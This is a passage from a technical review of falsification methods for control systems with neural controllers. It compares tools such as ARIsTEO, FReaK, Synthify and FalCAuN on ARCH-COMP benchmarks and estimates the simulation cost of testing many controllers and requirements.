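Yusuf and Gaaloul suggest that the added complexity of AI-enabled models makes faults harder to detect. In each Simulink model, they counted the blocks that carry out control logic or process data, leaving out those for displays and formatting. They report that the AI-enabled versions had 25.7% more of these blocks and 20.5% more connections. The averages in their table give smaller increases, from 116.5 to 141.5 blocks (21.5%) and from 274.25 to 312 connections (13.8%).

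The AI-enabled versions were larger in six systems and smaller in two. The condenser grew from 35 core blocks to 89, while lane keeping shrank from 219 to 86. On average, the AI-enabled versions had more discrete-time and logic blocks and slightly fewer continuous-time ones. Their subsystems were also nested more deeply, at 7.75 levels compared with 6.38.

In Song and colleagues' results, the difficulty of falsification does not follow these model sizes. The parking model nearly doubled, from 89 core blocks to 173, and both of its neural controllers failed on the first simulation. The reactor model shrank from 129 to 116, and no algorithm falsified any of its three neural controllers. Eight systems are too few to rule out a link, but these results give little support to the claim that faults are harder to find in larger models.

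There is also no strong reason to expect such a link. A black-box search uses only inputs and scores, so extra blocks affect it only if they change the system's behaviour or slow down the simulation. Block count is also a poor measure of a network's complexity, because Simulink can represent an entire trained policy as one block, whether the network has a hundred weights or a million.

### Where the limits on commands went

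*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) found that fewer of the AI-enabled controllers contained blocks that enforce constraints, a structural difference that could matter more. One example is a saturation block, which cuts off a signal at a fixed limit. Such blocks appeared in 10 of the 31 traditional controllers (32.3%) and four of the 31 AI-enabled ones (12.9%).

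The researchers conclude that safety limits have moved from the model into training. A designer of a conventional motor controller might add a block that caps the current. With reinforcement learning, the designer can instead subtract reward whenever the current is too high. The trained network may then keep the current low, but no part of the finished model guarantees it.

The headline figures depend heavily on one group of models. Of the 31 AI-enabled controllers, 23 came from reinforcement learning and shared a standard Simulink template with no constraint blocks. The other eight used either fuzzy logic, which combines graded rules, or neural networks trained in other ways. Four of these eight had constraint blocks, a larger share than among the traditional controllers, where eight of the 11 PID controllers had them and none of the six model predictive controllers did. The lack of constraint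 blocks therefore seems to be a feature of this template and of certain design methods, not of AI control as a whole. Yusuf and Gaaloul acknowledge that the template's uniformity affects their results.

A controller can also limit its output without a saturation block. A network's final layer can keep its output within a range, and model predictive control can include limits in its optimisation, so counting saturation blocks would miss both.

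Human reviewers may still believe that an AI-enabled controller has safety limits that it lacks. Yusuf and Gaaloul asked 13 practitioners to rate from 1 to 5 how essential each type of block was in 12 of the models. Constraint-related blocks averaged 3.1 for AI-enabled controllers and 2.5 for traditional ones, although they were rarer in the AI-enabled models. The researchers think the practitioners mistook other signal-processing blocks for safety limits.

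This study ran no falsification, so we do not know how the missing blocks affect a search. A network without a cap on its commands might break requirements more easily. An engineer would also have fewer visible thresholds on which to base a hand-written hint. A simple experiment would be to add a saturation block after a trained network and run the same tool on both versions.

No FAICYS tool or evaluation seems to have been released, so there is no evidence yet that FAICYS does better on neural controllers than S-TaLiRo.

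### The neural magnet controller

The ARCH-COMP competition has more recent results for one neural controller, the one for the hovering magnet. Its main requirement, NN, allows a tolerance of 0.005 + β × the reference, with β = 0.03, which gives 0.065 at a reference of 2. The variant NNβ raises β to 0.04, which gives 0.085 at the same reference. Another variant, NNx, keeps the reference close to 2.

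The table shows successes out of ten and the mean number of simulations in successful trials, from Khandait and colleagues.

| Method | NN, Instance 1 | NN, Instance 2 | NNβ, Instance 2 | NNx, Instance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10; 38.6 | 10; 277.2 | no result | 8; 457.1 |
| ARIsTEO | 3; 25.0 | 10; 129.2 | 4; 357.8 | 10; 141.5 |
| ATheNA | 10; 198.3 | 10; 52.9 | 1; 305.0 | 10; 227.6 |
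| ForeSee | 10; 72.9 | 10; 126.6 | 5; 808.8 | 0 |
| ConBO-LS | 10; 366.9 | 10; 75.9 | 0 | 10; 143.7 |
| GLLMPro | no entry | 10; 158.2 | 10; 170.1 | no entry |

The published layout makes the NNβ row hard to read, but Khandait and colleagues mention unconfirmed NNβ results from ARIsTEO and ATheNA. The entries with four and one successes are therefore most likely from these tools, not from random sampling, which would leave NNβ without a random baseline.

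Under Instance 1, random sampling beat every guided method on NN. ATheNA needed five times as many simulations and ConBO-LS more than nine times as many. ARIsTEO was quick when it succeeded but failed in seven trials. Even restarting it after every 50 simulations would take about 142 simulations on average.

Under Instance 2, the order reversed, and random sampling was the slowest of the six. The controller and requirement were the same, so the change must be due to the input format. Random sampling's averages suggest that about 2.6% of its inputs violated NN under Instance 1, compared with 0.4% under Instance 2. When violations are as common as they were under Instance 1, a guided search can improve little on random sampling.

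The tools also searched different signals under Instance 1, which makes that column harder to interpret. ConBO-LS starts each run with 100 sampled points. If 2.6% of its signals had violated NN, those points would have included a violation about 93% of the time. But its median was 236 simulations, so at least half of its runs found no violation in their first 100. Violations were probably rarer among its smooth signals than among the signals random sampling used.

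In NNβ, a small change in the requirement can greatly alter the falsification rate. When the tolerance at a reference of 2 rose by 0.02, ConBO-LS went from ten successes to none, although the controller had not changed. GLLMPro's ten confirmed counterexamples prove that violations still existed and that ConBO-LS missed them in all ten of its failures. Without GLLMPro's results, ConBO-LS's failures could have been mistaken for evidence that the controller was safe.

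The competition has no conventional version of the magnet controller, so its results can't directly show whether the neural network makes the search harder. A rough version of the matched test is still possible, because random sampling needs about as many simulations to falsify AT6c, a requirement for the conventional transmission (326.8), as it does to falsify NN under Instance 2 (277.2).

| Method, Instance 2 | NN (neural) | AT6c (conventional) |
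|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10; 277.2 | 10; 326.8 |
| ARIsTEO | 10; 129.2 | 6; 568.3 |
| ATheNA | 10; 52.9 | 10; 228.5 |
| ForeSee | 10; 126.6 | 10; 149.4 |
| ConBO-LS | 10; 75.9 | 9; 472.1 |
| GLLMPro | 10; 158.2 | 8; 239.1 |

All five guided tools did better on the neural controller, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that guidance stops working when the controller is a network. The comparison doesn't show that networks are easier to falsify, because the plants and requirements also differ, and AT6c has the added difficulty that engine speed can hide car speed in the score. The results suggest that the form of the requirement can matter more than the type of controller.

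The magnet controller is also an easy case, with one input and, under Instance 2, a search space of only three dimensions. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) reports that its tool, Synthify, had an 83.5% higher success rate than Ψ-TaLiRo on eight AI-enabled systems with the same budget, so a standard tool can miss violations in such systems.

### Using the network's activity to guide the search

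If standard tools do miss faults in neural controllers, one remedy is to look inside the network. *FalsifAI* does this by guiding the search with "time-aware coverage criteria", which measure coverage of the network's behaviour rather than of the input space.

Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software testing, where engineers check which lines of a program their tests have run. A neural network lacks the branches that determine which lines run, so researchers check which neurons are active instead. Each neuron computes a number from its inputs and counts as active when that number exceeds a chosen threshold. Simple neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test has activated.

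This measure works better for a network that classifies single images than for one that controls a car. A controller that issues a command every 0.1 seconds runs 500 times in a 50-second simulation. Over that many steps, a few ordinary tests may activate almost every neuron, and coverage then no longer distinguishes one test from another.

A time-aware criterion also measures when neurons are active. It might require a neuron to stay active for two seconds, or its activation to change sharply from one step to the next. Two inputs that activate the same neurons can then count as different if one causes a brief burst of activity and the other a long one.

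A search can combine this information with robustness. It simulates a varied set of inputs, keeps those that produce new patterns of activity, and then tries to lower the robustness score starting from those inputs. This could help where the score is flat or the search is stuck in a local minimum, because coverage can still guide it to different inputs. But the tool needs access to the network's internal values, so an engineer could not use it on a controller that a supplier delivers as a sealed component.

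The main objection is that unusual activity in the network may have little to do with failures of the system, because a violation depends on the network and the plant together. Suppose the magnet overshoots only when the reference rises twice, three seconds apart, because the second command arrives while the magnet is still swinging. The network may respond to each rise with a familiar pattern of activity. A search for new patterns would then not favor this input, and might spend its time on inputs that produce strange combinations of neuron activity but no overshoot.

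High coverage is also not enough to tell whether a controller is safe or the tool is weak. If a search activates every neuron in every required way and finds no violation, the result is reassuring only if faults tend to occur with unusual neuron activity. Before building a search on this assumption, researchers could test it by simulating several thousand random inputs and checking whether those that produce rare activity patterns have lower robustness than the others.

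Testing whether coverage improves the search itself requires comparing three versions of the same tool. One would use robustness alone, one would add the controller's neuron activity, and one would instead add activity from an untrained network of the same size that reads the same signals. If the untrained network helped as much as the controller's neuron activity, the benefit would come from trying more varied inputs, and a tool could get it without access to the controller's neurons.

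## What limits the search on a single system

A search that could find a neural controller's faults is of little use if it takes months. The time it needs is roughly

N × (p + c) + a

Here N is the number of simulations, p is the time the plant model takes in each one, and c is the time the controller takes. The last term, a, is the time the tool spends on its own computation, such as choosing inputs and fitting surrogates.

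*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* reports that Ψ-TaLiRo took about 519 seconds to run fifty trials on a simple car that a neural network steers along a road. The network accounted for 79% of that time, the car model for 14% and the tool itself for 7%. A detailed engine model in place of the simple car could easily take the largest share.

The time per simulation determines which search methods an engineer has time to use. A 12-hour overnight run allows 43,200 simulations of one second each, 720 of one minute or 12 of one hour.

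### What a count of simulations leaves out

ARCH-COMP compares tools by the number of simulations, N, because the teams use different computers and don't have to report running times. N determines nearly all of the running time when each simulation takes hours, but when a simulation takes only a second, the tool's own computation can matter just as much.

Part-X is the only tool for which Khandait and colleagues report the share of running time spent on simulation. The share ranges from 39.2% on the F-16 model to 96.2% on the requirement that all five cars keep their distance. For each second of simulation, Part-X therefore spent about 1.55 seconds on its own computation for the F-16 and 0.04 seconds for the cars. The share also varies between requirements for the same model, from 50.6% to 93.9% on the transmission. The organisers plan to reintroduce this ratio in the competition once they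 have formally defined it.

A tool's own computation can also grow during a search. Fitting a standard Gaussian process to n results takes time proportional to n³, so fitting one to 1,500 results takes 3,375 times as long as fitting one to 100.

The count of simulations omits model training, which some tools do before the trial starts, and surrogate runs, which some tools do many times between real simulations. ARIsTEO, for example, may run its surrogate up to 1,500 times per trial in addition to 1,500 real simulations.

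### How control points enlarge the search space

If a model has m inputs with k control points each, every candidate is a list of m × k numbers. Each extra number doubles the number of corners of the search space (combinations of lowest and highest values). For four models under the fixed input format, the table shows how uniform random sampling performed, giving successes out of ten and the mean number of simulations.

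| Model | Numbers per candidate | Corners | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering magnet | 3 | 8 | NNx: 8; 457.1 |
| Pacemaker | 5 | 32 | 6; 575.8 |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | 2,048 | AFC29: 10; 25.1 |
| Five cars | 40 | 1.1 trillion | CC1: 10; 16.4 |

The difficulty of finding a violation depends on how many of the input numbers have to be right at once, and how precisely. A violation that needs five particular numbers in the top tenth of their ranges is equally rare among random candidates of ten numbers and of forty. Trying every corner of the five-car search space would take about 35,000 years at one per second, yet random sampling violates CC1, a limit on the gap between the last two cars, after about 16 simulations. The magnet's search space has only three numbers, but random sampling takes hundreds of simulations to find a violation there.

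Extra control points make the search harder when they split one action into many. If a violation needs a high throttle for 20 seconds, the search has to find four suitable values when the throttle can change every five seconds, but 20 when it can change every second. Using fewer control points reduces the computation needed, but it also excludes short actions such as a tap of the brake.

### Four ways to run fewer simulations

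The next table compares four tools that try to reduce N, again under the fixed input format. It gives successes out of ten, then the mean number of simulations. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its figures are the 2024 results listed in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | FReaK (2024) | FlexiFal | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 0 | 10; 4.5 | no result | 10; 30.7 |
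| AT53 (third gear) | 10; 1.5 | 10; 1.7 | 10; 3.9 | 10; 75 | 10; 13 |
| AT6b (engine and speed) | 10; 472.2 | 4; 981.8 | 10; 17.4 | 10; 265 | 10; 53.3 |
| CC3 (two gaps) | 10; 19.6 | 10; 18.9 | 10; 2.6 | 10; 280 | 10; 14.1 |
| CC4 (one gap, nested times) | 0 | 0 | 10; 1,349.9 | no result | 8; 43.6 |
| CCx (all four gaps) | 6; 396.7 | 8; 231.4 | 7; 1,723.6 | 10; 1,100 | 10; 39.8 |

**ARIsTEO** replaces the whole system, plant and controller, with a short linear formula. For one input u and one output y, the formula used in the competition has the form

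y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3)

where t counts time steps. ARIsTEO fits the four coefficients to one run of the real model, and refits them whenever a violation of the formula turns out to be spurious.

This works well if a rough idea of the dynamics is enough. On AT53 under Instance 1, where teams choose their own signals, ARIsTEO needed 3.7 simulations on average, compared with 18.6 for random sampling. At two hours per simulation, that would save about 30 hours. But on AT6b, AT6c and the combined requirement AT6abc, ARIsTEO failed in all ten trials under Instance 1, while random sampling always succeeded. These requirements involve engine speed, which drops suddenly at gear changes, and a linear formula can't reproduce those drops. At two hours per simulation, a failed trial of 1,500 simulations would take 125 days.

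**FReaK** also uses a linear surrogate, but a richer one based on the mathematician Bernard Koopman's idea that a nonlinear system can become linear if one tracks more quantities. For example, the system x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) and y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + x(t)² is nonlinear because of the square. If one also tracks z = x², then z(t+1) = 0.25·z(t) and y(t+1) = 0.8·y(t) + z(t), so all three equations are linear. Real systems can seldom be made exactly linear this way, so FReaK tracks many functions of the state and fits an approximate linear model.

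With a linear model, FReaK can compute the set of all behaviours that the permitted inputs could produce, and a solver then finds the one with the lowest robustness. FReaK runs the corresponding input on the real system and refits the model if the requirement still holds. ARIsTEO instead tries inputs on its surrogate one at a time, so it may miss the worst one.

FReaK needed the fewest simulations in the table on three of the six requirements, but well over 1,000 on CC4 and CCx. In 2024 it also found no violation of the F-16 requirement or of AFC33, a limit on an engine's air-fuel ratio, while FlexiFal found violations of both. The simulation counts exclude the solver's work. The solver has to choose between alternatives wherever a formula contains "or" or "eventually", and in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the number of choices. Long nested requirements may therefore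 take a long time even when FReaK needs few simulations.

**FlexiFal** offers two surrogates, one of which is a neural network that predicts the system's state from the starting state, the input signal and the time. FlexiFal then attacks this network with programs written to fool image classifiers. These programs use the network's gradients to find input changes that push its output towards a forbidden value. FlexiFal can also use neural network verifiers.

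Building the network for the transmission took 21 minutes of simulation and four hours of training. At the speed of FlexiFal's other runs on this model, 21 minutes is enough for roughly 5,000 simulations, more than three times the competition's limit. Once the network was built, an attack on AT1 took a tenth of a second, but FlexiFal succeeded in only one of ten trials. The network method handles only requirements that forbid certain states. Of the 37 requirements in the experiment, 24 were of this kind, and the method found violations of 14 of them.

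With its other surrogate, a decision tree, FlexiFal violated 33 of the 37, and this version enters the competition. The tree predicts robustness through a series of tests on single numbers, such as whether the first throttle value is above 60. FlexiFal finds the branch with the lowest predicted score, combines the test results along it into a set of ranges, and draws random inputs from those ranges. For the F-16, training the tree took 0.2 of 537 seconds, and almost all of the time went into simulation. After the first violation, FlexiFal needs few extra simulations to find more. On the F-16, it found the first after 400 simulations and had found 50 after 500.

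A tree works poorly when many values must fall in the right ranges at once. If a violation needs five throttle values in the upper half of their ranges, only about nine of 280 random simulations will satisfy all five conditions, leaving only those nine examples of the combination to learn from. This may be why the tree version found no violation of AT1 within an hour.

**CRLFal** trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the input step by step. After each step, a monitor estimates how much the behaviour so far has contributed to a violation, and the agent receives this estimate as its reward. Most tools receive only one score at the end of a simulation, which gives little indication of which part of the input to change. On AT6b, for example, the engine must stay below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. If it exceeds that at second 12, CRLFal's rewards can direct the agent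 to the throttle values just before then.

CRLFal succeeded in every trial on 15 of the 16 requirements it attempted, although it stopped after 100 simulations. Random sampling was faster on easy requirements such as AT53, because CRLFal's agent needs some runs to learn anything.

The low counts are surprising for reinforcement learning. If the agent chooses a new input every five seconds, it makes seven choices in a 33-second simulation of the transmission, so 31 simulations give it only a little over 200 choices to learn from. An agent that has barely trained may produce values near the ends of the input ranges, and AT1 can be violated with such values. Running CRLFal with meaningless rewards would show how much the step-by-step feedback contributes. CRLFal had no entry for the magnet or the steam condenser, so the competition results do not show how well it works on neural controllers.

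### Replacing the neural controller with a simple program

Synthify, the tool from *Finding Safety Violations*, reduces c instead. It leaves the plant as it is and replaces the neural controller with a small program that imitates it. For the self-driving car, whose state consists of a heading angle η and a distance d from the centre of the road, the program is a single line:

steering = 0.207·η − 0.313·d − 0.272

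The original network has about 126,000 weights. The program needs two multiplications per step.

Synthify works as follows.

1. It writes a formula with blank coefficients for each controller output, using all the state variables.
2. It fills in the blanks with an evolution strategy. This method tries 50 slightly altered sets of coefficients at a time, measures how far each one's commands are from the network's, and moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the difference.
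3. It chooses one part of the requirement to attack.
4. It searches for a violation by simulated annealing, with the program in control of the plant.
5. It runs any violation again with the real network. If the violation is spurious, Synthify adjusts the coefficients on that input and continues.

Step 3 is meant to make the violations more varied. The car's requirement has four parts, which are the upper and lower limits on its heading and on its distance from the centre. In 50 trials, Ψ-TaLiRo found violations of only the two heading limits. Synthify picks a part at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far.

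Synthify's developers compared it with Ψ-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight systems with neural controllers. They started with 15 systems and left out seven that had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. They ran each tool for 50 trials per system and repeated the experiment ten times. Each cell in the table gives Ψ-TaLiRo's result first and Synthify's second. Coverage is the share of a requirement's parts for which the tool found a violation.

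| System | Trials with a violation | Seconds to find one violation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 99.8%; 100% | 6.1; 1.1 | 50%; 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 0%; 100% | none found by Ψ-TaLiRo | 0%; 25% |
| Quadcopter | 99%; 100% | 8.3; 4.1 | 75%; 100% |
| Self-driving car | 96.2%; 100% | 15.4; 5.5 | 50%; 100% |
| Lane keeping | 0%; 100% | none found by Ψ-TaLiRo | 0%; 90% |
| Four-car platoon | 42%; 100% | 129.2; 1.0 | 7.1%; 76.4% |
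| Eight-car platoon | 0%; 100% | none found by Ψ-TaLiRo | 0%; 81% |
| Oscillator | 99%; 100% | 6.8; 1.3 | 100%; 100% |

The average success rate rose from 54.5% with Ψ-TaLiRo to 100% with Synthify, which the developers report as a relative improvement of 83.5%. Nearly all of the gain comes from four systems, because Ψ-TaLiRo already succeeded in at least 96% of trials on the others. The developers also report that Synthify finds a violation 12.8 times as fast, but the ratio is only about three without the four-car platoon. Average coverage rose from 35.3% to 83.9%.

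Without the imitation program, Synthify took 781 seconds to run 50 trials instead of 97, and its success rate fell to 51.7%. The lower success rate is harder to explain than the longer time, because a trial allows the same number of search steps either way. Perhaps a linear controller produces smoother scores, which are easier for simulated annealing to follow. When Synthify did not choose one part of the requirement at a time, it still succeeded in every trial, but coverage fell to 46%.

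The programs often imitate the networks poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, their commands differed from the networks' by 0.19 on average. On the oscillator the difference was 0.40, which is more than the average difference of 0.33 between two numbers drawn at random from that range. Yet none of the oscillator's violations were spurious, which suggests that they depend little on the controller's exact commands. A low number of spurious violations is therefore weak evidence that a program imitates its network well.

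This can cause the search to miss faults in neural controllers. Suppose a network steers well everywhere except in a small region where it suddenly turns the wrong way. A linear program has no such region, so it can't guide the search toward the fault. Synthify is best at finding failures that the network shares with a simpler controller. An engineer could reserve some simulations for the real network to look for other failures.

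Synthify also stops helping once the network no longer takes most of the running time. In its own runs, the plant took 66% of the time, and the network and the program together took less than 10%. If a plant model takes an hour per simulation and the network takes a few seconds, a faster controller saves almost no time.

The developers also tried networks with 2,900 neurons, about four times as many as the same systems originally had. Synthify again succeeded in every trial, and Ψ-TaLiRo found slightly more violations in ten minutes with the larger steering network than with the smaller one (65.0 compared with 59.9). The larger controller may be easier to break, so the experiment does not show how search time grows with network size, but timing one simulation with each network would.

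### Cameras and complex surroundings

Synthify's formula needs a coefficient for every value the controller reads, so it does not suit cameras. For a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, a single command would need 49,153 coefficients. Searching over the images directly is infeasible because there are too many of them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, consider images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and the number of possible images of that size has more than four million digits.

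Their solution was to test the image classifier and the rest of the system separately. They applied it to an emergency braking system that uses radar for obstacles within 30 metres and a camera for those further away. They simulated the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. Both simulations need only two numbers, the starting speed and the distance to the obstacle. The real classifier matters only at speeds and distances where the car is safe with the always-right classifier but crashes with the always-wrong one.

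They then tested the real classifier on images for this region. This step requires no driving simulation. They varied the brightness of a road scene and the sideways position and distance of the car ahead. Finally, they simulated the braking system with the misclassified images. A start at 25 miles per hour and 40 metres led to a crash, while one at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres did not.

The savings depend on the three features, which a person chose and linked to the driving simulation by hand. A classifier that fails only in rain would pass, because rain is not one of them. The method can miss failures if the classifier's answer changes from one image to the next, because the brakes might then behave in a way that neither imaginary classifier produces. The method also needs a classifier whose answers can be checked, and a network that turns images straight into steering commands has no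 such intermediate answer.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, search over scenes instead. Their neural controller drives a small car around obstacles, using laser-scan images of 100 by 50 pixels. The search chooses only the six numbers that set the positions of three obstacles, and the simulator generates the images as the car drives.

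They also avoid simulating the same stretch of road twice. If the search moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car behaves exactly as before until its sensor first detects the change, so the simulator can resume from that moment. The search builds a tree of scenes, where each new scene slightly changes an earlier one. It usually extends the scene in which the car came closest to a collision, but sometimes a less explored one.

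The table gives averages over 20 searches on the longest of three tracks. A control step is one reading of the sensor followed by one command.

| Method | Scenes tested | Control steps simulated | Steps per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 240 | 21,726 | 91 |
| Genetic algorithm | 211 | 19,357 | 92 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 156 | 14,411 | 92 |
| Tree with random changes | 195 | 14,547 | 75 |
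| Best guided tree | 110 | 7,518 | 68 |

The guided tree tested 54% fewer scenes than random sampling and simulated 25% fewer steps per scene. Counting only simulations would miss the reduction in steps. On the shortest track, the tree with random changes needed 117 scenes, compared with 84 for random sampling, so the added complexity is not worthwhile on easy problems.

Partial simulation helps only if a change stays out of the sensor's view for a while. The car's sensor has a short range, but a camera with a clear view down a motorway might detect a new obstacle at once. Changes in weather or lighting affect every image, so the simulation would have to start from the beginning. The simulator must also be able to save its state and resume from it. Finding the moment to resume generally requires generating new sensor images along the old route, which could be the most computationally demanding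 part of the simulation if the camera images are realistic.

### The price of checking every input

When a proof is possible, it can take less time than a long search. CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof took 58 minutes, whereas it takes 35 days of one-second simulations to bound violations to a millionth of an input space.

The computation needed for a proof rises steeply with the size of the problem. A reachability tool may have to divide the inputs into pieces and check each one, and halving the range of each of the five cars' 40 numbers would give 1.1 trillion pieces. Elimelech and colleagues consider reachability analysis limited to relatively simple systems or special cases. For neural controllers, this means networks with a known, suitable structure or few inputs, which rules out most camera-based systems.

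Falsification can handle those systems, but slow simulations limit it too. At one minute per simulation, CRLFal's average of about 40 simulations on CCx would take 40 minutes, and random sampling's 397 would take less than seven hours. At one hour per simulation, CRLFal would take more than a day and a half and random sampling more than two weeks. A 12-hour overnight run would then fit only 12 simulations, fewer than any of the tools compared above averaged on CC4 or CCx.

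## Testing many controllers and configurations

Engineers usually test a neural controller more than once, because its behavior can change when they retrain it or change the learning algorithm or random seed. The seed is the number that determines the network's starting weights and the random choices in its training. The plant varies too. A car may carry one person or five, and a carmaker may sell the same cruise control in a hatchback and a van. Each combination of plant, trained controller and settings is a separate configuration.

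Four learning algorithms with five seeds each give 20 controllers. With three vehicle masses and two kinds of tyre, these become 120 configurations.

An engineer can avoid part of this growth by letting the tool search over a plant parameter such as the car's mass. Mass then adds one number to each candidate input instead of tripling the number of configurations, and the search also covers the masses in between. However, the tool stops at the first violation, so a failure with a full car would not show whether the lighter car is safe. The tool can't search over seeds this way, because networks from neighboring seeds are no more alike than networks from distant ones.

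### The full cost

If no search finds a violation, every trial uses its whole budget, and the total time is

configurations × requirements × trials × budget × seconds per simulation

Testing 20 controllers against five requirements each, with the competition's ten trials of 1,500 simulations, would require 1.5 million simulations. If each simulation took 10 seconds, the total would be 15 million seconds, or about 174 days on one machine.

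Industrial models can be far more demanding. Lidén Eddeland describes two Volvo models with 58 and 36 specifications, and says that a simulation of about a minute is long for such work. At a minute per simulation, ten full trials on 58 specifications would take 604 days for a single configuration.

These are worst cases, and faulty controllers usually take less time than safe ones. Suppose the tool finds a violation in 15 of the 20 controllers in the example after 100 simulations each, and the engineer rejects each one immediately. Testing those 15 takes about four hours in total. Testing the other five, in which the tool finds no violation, takes 43 days.

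### Missed violations add up

If an engineer runs one trial on each of 20 faulty controllers, and each trial has a 10% chance of missing the fault, the chance of missing at least one fault is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. On average, the engineer would miss two.

Three independent trials would all miss a given fault with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance of missing at least one of the 20 faults falls to 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. This takes up to three times as long. But the engineer runs another trial only if the earlier ones found nothing, so a faulty controller takes 1.11 trials on average and a safe one takes three.

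The calculation fails if the tool cannot find some of the faults. A tool that always misses the same two controllers out of 20 also has a 10% miss rate, but repeating the search will not help with those two. S-TaLiRo's 60 failed trials on one neural engine controller suggest this problem, since one of Breach's two algorithms, Global Nelder-Mead, falsified the same controller every time. Repeating FalCAuN may not help either, since its runs appear to be identical. It is safer to divide the three trials among different tools, or to use one trial for uniform random sampling.

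Other faults are just hard to find. According to *RQ2*, two of the four search algorithms each found a violation in one of 30 trials on one neural cruise controller, and the other two found none. At a success rate of one in 30, three trials would miss the fault 90% of the time. Finding it with 95% probability would take about 90 trials, or up to 27,000 simulations.

Another problem is that retraining a controller until the tool finds nothing selects for faults that the tool misses. Suppose 5% of newly trained controllers are safe, and the tool misses the fault in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 controllers, 50 would pass because they are safe and 95 because the tool missed their faults, so about two-thirds of those that pass would be faulty. A final test with a different tool could catch some of these faulty controllers.

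### One budget for all requirements

The simplest way to share work is to check every requirement on every simulation. In the example, this would cut the worst case from 174 days to 35, because the five requirements would share 1,500 simulations per trial.

ConBO-LS, the Bayesian optimisation method in Ψ-TaLiRo, is based on this idea. It starts from the conjunction of all a model's requirements, which fails as soon as any one of them does. The tool simulates 100 sampled inputs, then chooses further inputs one at a time, concentrating on the requirements that look most promising. When an input violates one requirement, the tool drops that requirement and continues with the rest. Khandait and colleagues say it also uses dependencies between requirements, so a simulation aimed at one can inform the search on another.

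The standard score of a conjunction is the lowest of its parts' scores, so it hides the others. Lidén Eddeland explains how minBO, another Bayesian method for several requirements, keeps that information by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each requirement's scores and updating all of them after every simulation. For each requirement, minBO finds the input with the greatest expected improvement. It then simulates the best of these candidates. With ten requirements, it has to fit ten Gaussian processes, so it saves simulations but requires extra computation.

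On the transmission model under Instance 2, ConBO-LS violated an average of nine of the ten requirements with a single budget of 1,500 simulations instead of ten separate budgets. Random sampling can share simulations just as easily, because its inputs don't depend on the requirement. It violated nine of the ten requirements in every trial, so one shared run of 1,500 random simulations should also violate about nine on average. ConBO-LS did better on AT1, and random sampling did better on two of the requirements that combine engine speed and car speed.

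For the five cars, ConBO-LS found violations of 5.1 of the six requirements on average, and random sampling found violations of 4.6. Most of the benefit on these two models therefore comes from sharing simulations, and the guided search adds little.

Sharing also requires the input ranges to match. For the neural magnet controller, the requirement NN allows reference values from 1 to 3, while NNx allows only 1.95 to 2.05. Under Instance 2, all three values of a random input for NN would fall in the NNx range about once in 8,000 draws.

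*Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) also evaluates all requirements together. It uses a generative adversarial network, trained during the search, to propose the inputs.

These methods still work after retraining because they reuse nothing from the old controller. For the same reason, testing 20 controllers takes 20 separate searches.

### Reusing a learned automaton

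FalCAuN reuses a model of the system instead of individual simulations. Masaki Waga introduced the method in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020). It combines automata learning with model checking:

1. The tool restricts the inputs, which on the transmission leaves six combinations of throttle and brake to choose from every two seconds. Thresholds turn the outputs into symbols, such as "speed below 120".
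2. It simulates selected input sequences and groups those after which the system seems to respond in the same way. Each group becomes a state of a Mealy machine, an automaton that gives an output symbol for each input symbol.
3. A model checker searches the machine for an input sequence that violates the requirement.
4. The tool simulates that sequence on the real model. If the violation is genuine, the search ends. Otherwise, the tool uses the mismatch to correct the machine.
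5. If the model checker finds no violation, the tool looks for an input on which the machine and the real model disagree, and learns from that.

Ten choices in a row, with six options each, allow about 60 million input sequences. A 50-state machine would describe the response to all of them with 300 transitions. Once the tool has learned the machine, it can check a second requirement without starting again.

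The competition results don't seem to include this saving. FalCAuN needed 449 simulations for AT6c and 616 for AT6abc, which combines AT6a, AT6b and AT6c. Any violation of AT6c also violates AT6abc, so with a shared machine FalCAuN should have found violations of both after 449 simulations. The counts therefore probably come from separate runs.

A shared machine also has to distinguish more outputs. AT1 needs only two output symbols, for speeds below 120 and speeds of 120 or more. The transmission's speed and engine requirements together use four speed thresholds and two engine thresholds, which divide the outputs into up to 15 combinations. A machine that tracks all of them may have many more states and so take more simulations to learn.

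Short time limits are also a problem for FalCAuN. The gear requirements include a limit of a tenth of a second, so FalCAuN would need about 300 steps to cover 30 seconds, compared with 15 at its usual step of two seconds. It has no results for these requirements.

Retraining the controller can make the whole machine wrong, because the machine describes the plant and controller together. A small change in the network's commands might leave most transitions intact, but a new driving style could change nearly all of them. An engineer could check the old machine by simulating 300 random input sequences with the new controller. If the machine predicted every output correctly, the engineer could be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most about 1% of such sequences, though a fault introduced by retraining could still be among them.

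There is little evidence about how well the method handles neural controllers. In the 2026 competition, FalCAuN found no violation on the steam condenser and was not entered for the magnet.

### Focused testing of many requirements

*Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* (Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson, 2022) presents a method for testing models with dozens of requirements. The method came from work at Volvo, where engineers add new functions to a system while still testing the old ones.

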